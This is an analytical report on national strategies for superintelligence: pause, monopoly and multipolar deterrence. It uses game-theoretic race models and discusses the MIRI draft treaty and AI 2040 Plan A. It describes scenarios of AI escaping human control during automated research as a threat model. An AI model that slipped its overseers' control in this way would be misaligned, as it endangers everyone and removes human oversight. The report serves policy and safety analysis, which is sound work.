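# Pause, monopoly or multipolar balance: how well three strategies for advanced AI hold up under competition between states

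## The three strategies and the tests they must pass

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several companies are trying, and governments have begun to ask what to do if a rival succeeds. Writers on the subject propose three main strategies. A government can agree with its rivals to pause, either halting the development of more capable AI or setting a ceiling on it. It can seek a monopoly, in which one state, project or coalition reaches superintelligence first and keeps sole control of it. Or it can help maintain a multipolar balance, in which several powers have advanced AI and stop one another from gaining dominance. Each strategy rests on a guess about how the rival, usually the United States or China in this literature, will behave. A pause depends on the rival keeping the agreement, a monopoly on it falling behind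 and accepting that, and a balance on it backing down when threatened.

### What a government would be afraid of

Superintelligence means AI well beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), the term more common in the news. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. A superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs.

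Training and running such systems takes compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. Compute matters to strategists because it is physical. Only a handful of firms can make the best chips, and satellites can photograph the data centres that house them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of the data company Scale AI. It compares AI chips to enriched uranium and cites a correlation of over 95% between the compute behind a model and its scores on standard tests. If that is right, a government that monitors a rival's chips can roughly estimate how capable the rival's AI is.

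They are most alarmed by the prospect of AI that automates AI research, which they call an "intelligence recursion". Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. On paper, that equals the labour of a million researchers working around the clock. A tenfold speed-up would be enough to fit a decade of progress into a year, so the argument can hold even if bottlenecks such as slow experiments remove most of the gain. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge the sceptics' reply that brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production. This is a good reason to doubt that new weapons or factories would appear overnight, but it has less force against better software, which a company can copy as soon as it exists.

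Fast automated research could also lead to loss of control, where humans can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Control could also be lost gradually, as business and the military grow dependent on automation, or because someone releases a dangerous system on purpose. Between rival states, losing control during automated research matters most, because a state that rushes exposes everyone to that risk. Hendrycks and colleagues think loss of control would be the likely result of a full-speed recursion under existing safeguards. They argue that these safeguards are unreliable and that nobody can safely rehearse the later stages, but they offer no calculation.

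If the state keeps control of its AI, it may hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals lastingly. This advantage is usually described in military terms. Superintelligent systems might cancel an enemy's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by designing a missile defence that works. A weapon that could wreck a country's power grid but left its missiles alone would not count. Analysts disagree about whether any AI could cancel a nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat such schemes and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. Rendall and colleagues, who report both views, answer that even unfounded worries about a first strike could make states quicker to launch their own weapons.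 This seems right, and it means that a government's beliefs about whether AI can provide a decisive advantage may matter as much as whether it can.

So a rival's project looks threatening whether or not the rival keeps control of it. Losing control would endanger every state, while keeping control of a powerful enough AI would let the rival dominate all the others. Hendrycks and colleagues base their whole case on this dilemma, which implies that safety work by one side does little to reassure the other. Suppose Beijing expects an American project to produce superintelligence and puts the chance of its escaping control at 20%. If American engineers then reduce that chance to 2%, the risk of a disaster for all falls by 18 points, but the chance that Washington ends up with an obedient superintelligence rises by the same amount. Beijing presumably prefers domination to extinction, but hardly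 by enough to take no action.

The dilemma does not cover every case. An ally of the United States might not mind an American success, and a project could stay under control but produce nothing decisive. Hendrycks and colleagues expect trouble even in the second case, because China would treat the attempt itself as a severe escalation.

A race also makes an accident more likely. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials racing a rival would accept a 10 per cent or higher chance of losing control of AI, which is at least 33,000 times Compton's limit.

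### Where the comparison comes from

The best-known version of the choice between pause, monopoly and multipolar balance is in section 3.4 of *Superintelligence Strategy*, where Hendrycks and colleagues reject three existing proposals. They consider hands-off development, with no restrictions on AI companies, chips or models, neither credible nor coherent as a matter of national security. They argue that a voluntary moratorium fails because militaries want exactly the capabilities that would trigger it, and because a treaty without verification would be ineffective. A monopoly fails, in their view, because rivals would not wait for it to succeed. Their own "Multipolar Strategy" combines deterrence between the great powers with efforts to keep AI chips and dangerous models from terrorists and to build up national strength.

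Hendrycks and colleagues are thus a party to the dispute, and the way they sort the options favors their side. In a later table, they group policies by low, medium and high control. Pausing AI and building a state monopoly are both under "high", their own proposals are in the middle, and they recommend the middle every time. A supporter of a pause could also fairly object to how they treat a moratorium. They dismiss it because it lacks verification, yet a few pages later they recommend inspections, including inspections by AI systems that would reveal no secrets, to stabilize their own standoff. If such inspections are feasible, they could also help enforce a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that states will renege on treaties that aren't backed by force, and that the threat of sabotage would make a rival accept inspections. Calling one option moderate does not settle this disagreement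 about what makes states submit to inspection.

Other papers divide the strategies differently. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (SammyDMartin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) compares cooperative development with a global moratorium and a bid for strategic advantage. It finds that the best choice depends on how soon transformative AI arrives and how hard it is to make AI do what its makers intend. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers four options: an internationally agreed halt, a US national project, light-touch regulation and the threat of sabotage. It is also partisan, calling every option except the halt "reckless and dangerous". It rates the halt low on three of four core risks and the national project high on three.

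Some version of the pause and some version of the monopoly appear in all these comparisons. The disagreement is over what else belongs beside them, cooperation or mutual threats. (The comparisons are not entirely independent, either: Hendrycks and colleagues thank Corin Katzke, a co-author of the 2024 analysis, for contributing to their draft.)

### The strategies as their supporters see them

Supporters of a pause think nobody should build superintelligence until someone knows how to control it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) discusses the statement and cites the institute's polling, in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until its makers could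 show it to be safe and controllable. Here, a pause means one that rivals agree to, through voluntary commitments or a verified treaty.

Supporters of a monopoly expect someone to reach superintelligence even if states sign agreements against it, and would prefer that it be a state they trust. A single government project could enforce safeguards that competing companies would skip, and could keep the technology from spreading. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The sentence that Rendall and colleagues quote from the recommendation covers racing to AGI but not shutting rivals out afterwards. A less popular variant would give the monopoly to an international consortium.

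Supporters of a multipolar balance think that great powers will neither trust one another enough to stop nor let one of them win. They would use that mutual suspicion to maintain the balance. In the best-known version, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rivals threaten to sabotage any project that bids for dominance, while ordinary AI work continues. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing a situation that already largely exists, and deny advocating attacks on other countries' facilities.

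Hands-off development also has supporters, who argue that restrictions slow innovation and let China win, and that wide access does little harm because AI helps defenders more than attackers. This report uses it as the baseline for the other three strategies. It is what happens when governments do nothing, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* marks its near equivalent, the light-touch option, as the default. A pause, monopoly or balance has to do better than this baseline to justify its drawbacks, and when one of them breaks down, the result may be something like hands-off development.

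### Three questions about stability

A strategy is stable if it passes three tests: no party gains by abandoning it, it withstands errors, and it withstands shocks.

One test is whether any party gains by leaving. The answer depends largely on the winner's advantage, which is how much better off the first state to reach superintelligence is than the second. Where that advantage is small, a state gives up little by holding back. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* recounts that the institute pointed to the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who announced a roadmap towards superintelligence, with over 53 billion dollars of investment, shortly after the October 2025 statement. But the objection concerns a unilateral moratorium. It applies to an agreed pause only if China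 would refuse to sign, or would sign and then leave. In a balance, a state may be tempted to bid for dominance and hope that the others will not carry out their threats. In a monopoly, the excluded states never agreed to anything and have nothing to leave, so they decide instead whether to submit.

Each strategy must also be tested against cheating that goes undetected. A party to a pause might run a covert project, meaning AI development hidden from the other parties. A power in a balance might conceal how far its research has got, so its rivals would not know to sabotage it. The danger in both cases is breakout, a secret or sudden advance beyond what the arrangement allows. Whether breakout proves fatal depends on the response window, the time a state has to act before the result is decisive. A monopolist has the reverse problem. Spies may copy its model, and it may go on believing that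 it still has sole control.

Another test is whether a dispute would end in war. Each strategy can give a state grounds for a preventive attack, one made to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Deterrence depends on the fear of such an attack, so it matters a good deal which means of attack are available. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are willing to consider MAIM as an alternative to racing, but they warn that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. A pause faces the same test, because somebody has to decide what to do about a signatory caught cheating.

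The strategies do not all have to last equally long. The Future of Life Institute wants its prohibition only until the science is ready. Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend their standoff to last for decades, and hope it will give way to slow development of superintelligence under joint supervision. A pause or a balance that held for fifteen years might have done its job, but a monopoly that collapsed after fifteen years would have failed, because it was meant to last. A stable outcome is also not necessarily a good one, since a tyranny armed with superintelligence might pass all three tests once it was in place.

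### The pace of AI in late 2026

It is uncertain how far off any of this is, but AI is already speeding up AI research. The best public evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about eleven weeks studying internal data from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, and thought that most of the gain came from AI itself. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Human researchers still direct the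 work. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so counting a rival's chips may be a poor way to follow its progress. The public cannot check all of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

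## Setting out the rivals' choice as a game

Whether a government does better by racing or by pausing depends on what its rival does, and the rival faces the same problem. Game theory is the mathematics of such choices. The analyst lists what each player can do, assigns each player a numerical payoff for every combination of choices, and looks for an equilibrium, a combination in which no player could do better by changing its own choice alone. Equilibrium is a weaker property than stability, because an error or a shock may still move the players out of it.

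### A race in which carelessness buys speed

Most later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, a random number between 0 and a ceiling μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

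Suppose that no team knows its own capability or its rivals'. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. With n teams, it would have won one race in n anyway, and in those races the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ exceeds en. With μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If the two teams are only half as hostile (e = 0.5), it falls to zero.

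In the model, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when the two hostile teams can see each other's capabilities, because a leader with a rival close behind drops its precautions to stay ahead. This is a problem for proposals to have rival states inspect each other. But the teams in the model learn only who is ahead, whereas treaty inspectors would also report whether anyone was cheating.

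In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is never worse than defeat by the most hated rival. The model therefore leaves out governments that fear extinction more than subjection, and these are the governments most likely to agree to a pause.

### Letting catastrophe be worse than defeat

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which Edward Roussel and six colleagues published in May 2026, removes that limit. Two of the seven work at the Future of Life Institute, which wants a prohibition. Their model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each either pauses or races. Their choices depend on four quantities. The capability gap Δ measures how far the frontrunner leads in compute, research and wealth. The winner's advantage W runs from 0, where second place is as good as first, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. C is the cost of uncontrolled AI. σ is uncertainty, and the larger it is,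 the less a state's lead or its choice to race determines who wins.

For both states, a safe victory has a payoff of 1, a safe defeat 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C. If W = 1, defeat is total and has a payoff of 0. A government with C = 0 considers catastrophe as bad as total defeat, and one with C = 1 puts catastrophe as far below total defeat as victory is above it.

If a racing state wins, its AI has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues chose this figure as a judgement of what surveys of AI researchers imply, rather than an average of the answers. In those surveys, between 38% and 51.4% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale. If a pausing state wins, the risk is zero. This assumption favours pausing, because it supposes that the pause lasts until somebody has fully solved the control problem.

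When both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), or one half if they are equal. Racing against a pausing rival multiplies a state's odds by exp(0.15/σ). Each state then has two thresholds for C. Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both choose alike. A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

C > (W/0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1

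and it prefers to pause even while the rival races if

C > (0.85W/0.15) × (exp(0.15/σ) − 1) × q − 1.

These thresholds divide the possibilities into four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, catastrophe would be so harmful that a mutual pause is the only equilibrium. In Preemption, each state fears its rival's victory more than catastrophe, so both race. In Trust, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

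For equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas give thresholds of about 1.59 and 8.86. The states are in Preemption below 1.59, in Trust between the two thresholds, and in Safe Harmony above 8.86. Cutting W to 0.7 lowers the thresholds to 0.81 and 5.91. Doubling σ while keeping W at 1 lowers them to 0.76 and 2.16, because sprinting gives a state less of an advantage when the outcome depends more on luck.

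Now suppose one state has a clear lead and would win 88% of the races in which both states choose alike, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 as before. Both race if C is below 1.35, they are in Subversion if C is between 1.35 and 3.56, and a mutual pause is the only equilibrium if C is above 3.56. The laggard is harder to deter from racing because it has little to lose. If it is careful, it will almost certainly come second, and its carelessness can cause a catastrophe only if it wins. If the United States is the frontrunner, widening its lead would do more to discourage racing in Washington than in Beijing.

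Roussel and colleagues describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all. But in their formulas one of the two states always wins, even when both pause, so σ measures how much the winner depends on luck. The model's "pause" is in effect a slow, safe race to superintelligence. This matters because a state may value a lasting prohibition quite differently from a careful race that it has an even chance of losing.

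They also argue that governments' perception of C is rising, citing the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023 and the AI safety institutes that followed. This evidence is weak because governments give up very little by signing a declaration, and much of the polling they cite measures how likely people think a disaster is, which the model separates from how bad it would be.

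### A worked example

The following example is the author's own, and its round numbers come from none of the papers. Two equal states compete with W = 1. If only one races, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If both race, it is 27.75% (1 − 0.85 × 0.85), because each project is an independent source of danger. A state that races alone wins 90% of the time. Payoffs are on the same scale as before.

| Outcome for a state | Payoff | C = 1 | C = 2 | C = 3 |
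|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| It races, rival pauses | 0.765 − 0.15C | 0.615 | 0.465 | 0.315 |
| It pauses, rival races | 0.085 − 0.15C | −0.065 | −0.215 | −0.365 |
| Both race | 0.361 − 0.2775C | 0.084 | −0.194 | −0.471 |

The 0.765 is a 90% chance of winning times an 85% chance that nothing goes wrong, and the other entries are calculated the same way.

At C = 1, a state does better by racing whether its rival pauses (0.615 against 0.5) or races (0.084 against −0.065). Both therefore race and get 0.084 each, although each would have got 0.5 if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. Neither state can rely on the other's promise to pause unless something changes the payoffs.

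At C = 2, the best reply to a pause is to pause (0.5 against 0.465), but the best reply to a race is still to race (−0.194 against −0.215). This is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt or a coordination game, in which neither state wants to cheat on a pause but each will race if it expects the other to. At C = 3, pausing is best whatever the rival does.

Below about 1.77, racing is the best reply to either choice by the rival. Between about 1.77 and 2.17, both outcomes are equilibria, and above that range pausing is the best reply to either choice. With W = 0.5, the boundaries fall to about 0.38 and 0.58. A government that could credibly promise to share the benefits of superintelligence would therefore make a pause much easier to keep, even if nobody became more afraid of catastrophe.

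Between the boundaries, each state's choice depends on how confident it is that the other will pause. To choose a pause, it needs to be about 90% sure at C = 1.8, 38% sure at C = 2 and only 15% sure at C = 2.1. Inspections that are far from perfect can therefore support a pause if governments fear catastrophe enough. The mutual race remains a possible outcome however good the inspections are, as Gan also finds in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026).

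Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival does, but the text makes the intended order clear.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine.

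The weak point is how they rank the bad outcomes. They assume states care most about survival, and they treat total subjection to a rival as equal to human extinction. That amounts to C = 0, which gives a prisoner's dilemma in the worked example. Their conclusion still holds because they place a higher value on mutual restraint, which avoids war and preserves the present order. If a mutual pause is worth 0.8 in the example instead of 0.5, a state can never do better by racing alone, and the game is a trust dilemma even at C = 0. Much therefore depends on how content each state is with the present order. A power that resents that order, or expects to decline, would value a pause less.

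The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* starts from the same assumption that nothing happens if neither side builds superintelligence. It derives the rule that a trust dilemma begins where the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1/(1 + r), where r is how bad catastrophe would be divided by how good victory would be, both compared with the present. If r is 9, the chance must exceed 10%, and if r is 1, it must exceed 50%. By this rule, someone who insists that only a very high chance of catastrophe could justify stopping is treating extinction as hardly worse than defeat. The post is a reply to writers such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks that any arms control agreement would be extremely unstable in a tight race.

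### When a shared danger does not stop a race

Under Roussel and colleagues' formulas, the upper threshold for equal states is 8.86, compared with 2.17 in the worked example. The difference comes almost entirely from how much danger a second racer adds. In their model, only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. A lone racer wins about 82% of the time, which makes the total risk about 12%, and a second racer raises that risk only to 15%. In the worked example, a second racer nearly doubles the risk. A government deciding whether to join a race already under way should care about the danger its own entry would add, and if that is small, even a terrible catastrophe gives it little reason to stay out.

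*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), which Roussel and colleagues cite, models two countries choosing between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI gets A, the other gets B, and both lose c if either accelerates. This loss is the same if both accelerate, so the second racer adds no danger. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below one half. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain exceeds c and a coordination game if it is less than c. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.1, the dividing line is c = 3.2. Safe Harmony is impossible under these assumptions because, however large c is, a country whose rival accelerates will lose c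 anyway and does better by accelerating too.

Abraham and colleagues also let the game run for many rounds, with a probability p that AGI does not arrive in a given round. The countries then weigh the final prize against what AI earns them in the meantime, and they can punish a cheat by accelerating permanently. In the same example with c = 2, a single round is a prisoner's dilemma. If p is 0.9, the baseline pace needs to earn only 0.13 more per round than cheating for both countries to keep to it without any threat of punishment. If p is 0.2, it needs to earn 4.8 more. Restraint is therefore easier to maintain while AGI seems far off. But it is doubtful that restraint earns more in the meantime, since customers pay for better models.

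Tan (2026) models the extreme case of this logic in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (first version December 2025). One state launches its AI and becomes the leader, and the other becomes the follower. Both suffer equally if the AI escapes control, so the expected loss from catastrophe appears in both payoffs and cancels out when a state compares leading with following.

Suppose that launching costs 10, the AI has an 85% chance of being safe, each state would lose 200 in a catastrophe, and the follower gets none of the prize. Leading beats following if the prize is worth more than 10/0.85, or about 12. But launching has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than (10 + 0.15 × 200)/0.85, or about 47. If the prize is between 12 and 47, a state will launch even though it expects a loss, because it expects a larger loss from following. Tan calls this range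 the "suicide region". Doubling the loss from a catastrophe to 400 widens the region by raising its upper end to about 82 while the lower end stays the same.

A state that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's has a further reason to hurry. If it thinks its own AI is 85% likely to be safe and the rival's only 75%, launching first spares it an expected loss of 20, twice the cost of launching. It would therefore launch even without a prize, which means the most worried governments may be the quickest to act.

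Tan considers two remedies. The first is to make the leader post a bond, which it forfeits if it launches without a safety certificate. To work fully, the bond would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe to one state, which Tan admits nobody could pay. The second is to share the prize, which is the same remedy as lowering W in the worked example. In Tan's example, the follower would need to receive about 43% of the prize, close to an equal share, before the leader would wait as long as a planner acting for both states would choose.

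Tan's result is compatible with that of Roussel and colleagues because they ask different questions. Tan assumes that if one state holds back, the other launches, so the two never both pause and neither can avoid the catastrophe by waiting. Tan points out that nuclear deterrence is different because a state that does not strike first has a good chance of surviving. Tan's assumption seems too strong for a government deciding today whether to start a race, but it may be about right for one that believes its rival is weeks from success. If so, a pause is easiest to agree on long before anyone is close to superintelligence.

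*Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that scale up a dangerous technology and reaches a related conclusion. In a variant where danger persists after the firms stop, they are restrained by how fast the risk grows. A severe risk does not restrain them if it stays the same whatever they do next. In this variant, a higher background risk prolongs the race because the firms have less of a future to protect.

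### What the models leave out

All these models treat a state as a single person with settled preferences. Roussel and colleagues concede that an American government also plays a game at home, with a presidential election every four years, and may choose a policy that wins votes over one that serves the country in the long run. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments set the pace of their companies, which is far from obvious when private firms lead the field. A more serious problem, raised by Katzke and Futerman, is that whoever controlled a superintelligence would hold great power over their own country as well as foreign ones. A safe victory worth 1 to the people in charge of the project might be worth much less to the rest of the nation.

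Armstrong and colleagues find that adding teams increases the danger, except in some cases where each team knows its own capability but not the others'. In the worked example, a third racer with the same 15% risk would bring the total to 39%, and five racers would bring it to 56%. Each racer adds less than the one before, however, from 15 points for the first to less than 8 for the fifth. As the field grows, each state therefore has more reason to think that staying out would change little.

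Governments may also disagree about C, which is perhaps the most serious omission. Suppose that in the worked example Washington puts C at 3 and Beijing puts it at 1. Washington then pauses and Beijing races, whatever the other does. The result is the same as in Subversion, but without any gap in capability. Mistakes about the other side's fears can do as much harm as real differences. If both governments put C at 2 but each believes the other puts it at 1, each expects the other to race and therefore races. Each gets −0.194 when it could have had 0.5. Leaders might prevent this just by talking convincingly to each other about the danger, although a government that planned to race would also have good reason to sound worried.

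People may not calculate in this way. In the experiment behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, under three levels of maximum risk. Falling behind pushed players towards the unsafe choice. The risk fell on the player who took it, so the experiment does not test how people treat a danger they share with a rival. But it suggests that a government's position in the race could influence its choice more than a careful estimate of C would.

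### Where the three strategies fit

A pause aims to have both states hold back. In the worked example, if C is above 1.77, neither state gains by abandoning the pause while the other keeps to it, but until C passes 2.17, each needs some assurance that the other will hold back. Below 1.77, an agreement must also change the payoffs, by punishing cheats or sharing the prize.

A monopoly strategy aims for one state to race while the other does not. For equal states with the same C, this is never an equilibrium, because the racer prefers racing only if C is below 1.77 and the other state prefers pausing only if C is above 2.17. A state seeking a monopoly therefore needs its rival to fear catastrophe much more than it does itself, or it needs a way to stop the rival from racing. A lead does not solve this problem by itself. In Roussel and colleagues' model, one state races alone only in the Subversion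 world, and that state is the laggard.

A multipolar balance relies on deterrence, which lowers the payoff from racing. At C = 1, racing against a pausing rival yields 0.115 more than a mutual pause, so the threat of sabotage would remove the temptation to race if it carried an expected loss above 0.115. At C = 0, the loss would have to exceed 0.265. Deterrence can therefore work on a government that considers a catastrophe no worse than total defeat and that the shared danger alone would not stop from racing. As *Against racing to AGI* points out, mutual deterrence slows both sides down, and if it succeeds, the outcome is much the same as under a pause. However, states may carry out the sabotage they threaten. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a single round between the United States and China in which, at equilibrium, each sabotages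 the other.

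## A pause: what the parties would agree and why they might leave

People use the word "pause" for three different arrangements. One state can stop developing more capable AI, whatever its rivals do. Rivals can promise each other to stop, relying only on their spies to check whether the others comply. Or they can sign a treaty that limits what each may do and provides for inspection and punishment.

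A country that stops alone gains very little time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

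Hendrycks and colleagues mostly criticise a pause that relies on mutual promises. In the moratorium they describe, the great powers promise to stop once tests find that a model can do something hazardous, such as hacking or operating on its own, but nothing forces them to. They object that treaties lack verification and enforcement, which is a reason to write a better treaty. Two groups have tried, one proposing that AI development stop where it is and the other that it continue under a shared limit.

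### The MIRI draft: a halt with no end date

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley whose staff think superintelligence built with present methods could well cause human extinction. In November 2025 they published a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each.

The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every state. At first, only they would sit on its Executive Council, which would act only by consensus. A technical body would coordinate inspections and could tighten the limits in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could declare itself bound without signing, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members could still buy and use AI chips under supervision, but would normally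 refuse to sell them to non-members.

The treaty would ban any training run that takes more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need no permission. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the upper limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about three times that amount. People could keep using those models, but nobody could retrain one with more than 10²³ FLOP. Governments would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips into monitored data centres. Sixteen H100s, which cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, would take a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

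A limit on computation fails if researchers keep making training more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without approval. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training of general-purpose AI, training across scattered chips, and better AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery, stays legal. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research, but they think the restriction is enforceable because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and track where they work.

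A government accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. Inspectors could demand entry to a suspect site within 24 hours, up to twenty times a year in any one country. Penalties would start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. All members would have agreed in advance not to treat such measures as aggression.

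The Council must agree unanimously before inspectors can enter a suspect site, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of itself. Each could presumably also veto a finding that it had broken the treaty. Other members would then have to rely on the article that lets any member with credible evidence act on its own. The draft therefore works like an ordinary arms control treaty against a small country, but between the United States and China it comes close to the mutual threats that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, though both sides would know far more about each other's declared data centres.

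A state could leave on twelve months' notice. Before leaving, it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and the others could still attack it if it then pursued superintelligence. The treaty would have no end date, but leaders might lift it once researchers had a record of several years of solving the problems of controlling AI. Reaching that point could take decades.

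Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a pause would have many drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, industry and financial markets would suffer, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspectors might also leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers to watch researchers and data centres.

Scher and colleagues prudently assume in their draft that rivals will cheat if they can. They also assume that the rivals' leaders have come to fear superintelligence enough to accept the draft's terms. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should persuade those leaders, but concede that in mid-2025 it had persuaded neither Washington nor Beijing. When they republished the draft in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still saw no political will for it.

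One of the draft's technical assumptions is out of date. It controls how people train AI much more tightly than how they use it, because in August 2025 existing models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. By October 2026, METR had assessed Anthropic and attributed most of a doubling in the company's pace of improvement to AI. Scher and colleagues themselves warn that once models can do such work, the parties to a pause must also police how models are used, which is harder and more intrusive than controlling training. A pause signed today would probably need controls on use from the start.

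### Plan A: a ceiling that rises

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, presents the rival plan as a year-by-year story in which things go well. The project is a nonprofit headed by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and is best known for its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. The group recommends its proposal, which it calls Plan A, without claiming it will happen. The table gives the plan's timetable.

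| Period | What happens under Plan A |
|---|---|
| 2028–29 | AI dominates the American presidential election, and the new president proposes a deal to China |
| After the deal | Both countries declare their chips, and all new training stops while they negotiate the rules |
| Early 2030s | Training resumes under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate |
| Mid-2030s | The ceiling stops at about the level of the best human experts, and AIs of that level work on the control problem |
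| About 2040 | If the problem is solved, work on superintelligence restarts |

Without the deal, in the project's story, superintelligence arrives in 2030. If the control problem is still unsolved in 2040, the pause can continue.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes the terms in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips and move nearly all existing ones into data centres that each side could audit. Private companies would keep training and selling AI there, but they would have to publish their research, or as Kokotajlo put it in Axios' *First look*, "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. The plan deliberately lets slower companies and countries catch up, because Kokotajlo's group fears a monopoly almost as much as a loss of control.

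The plan does not stop AI altogether because its authors do not expect a deal to last. Alexander gives three reasons for getting results within a decade or two: treaties fall apart, a covert project might eventually succeed, and better hardware will one day let a university laboratory run dangerous training. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says that a complete shutdown, which it calls Plan S, could plausibly collapse into another race within about ten years. It recommends Plan S to anyone who expects the deal to be stable and doubts that more capable AI would help much with safety.

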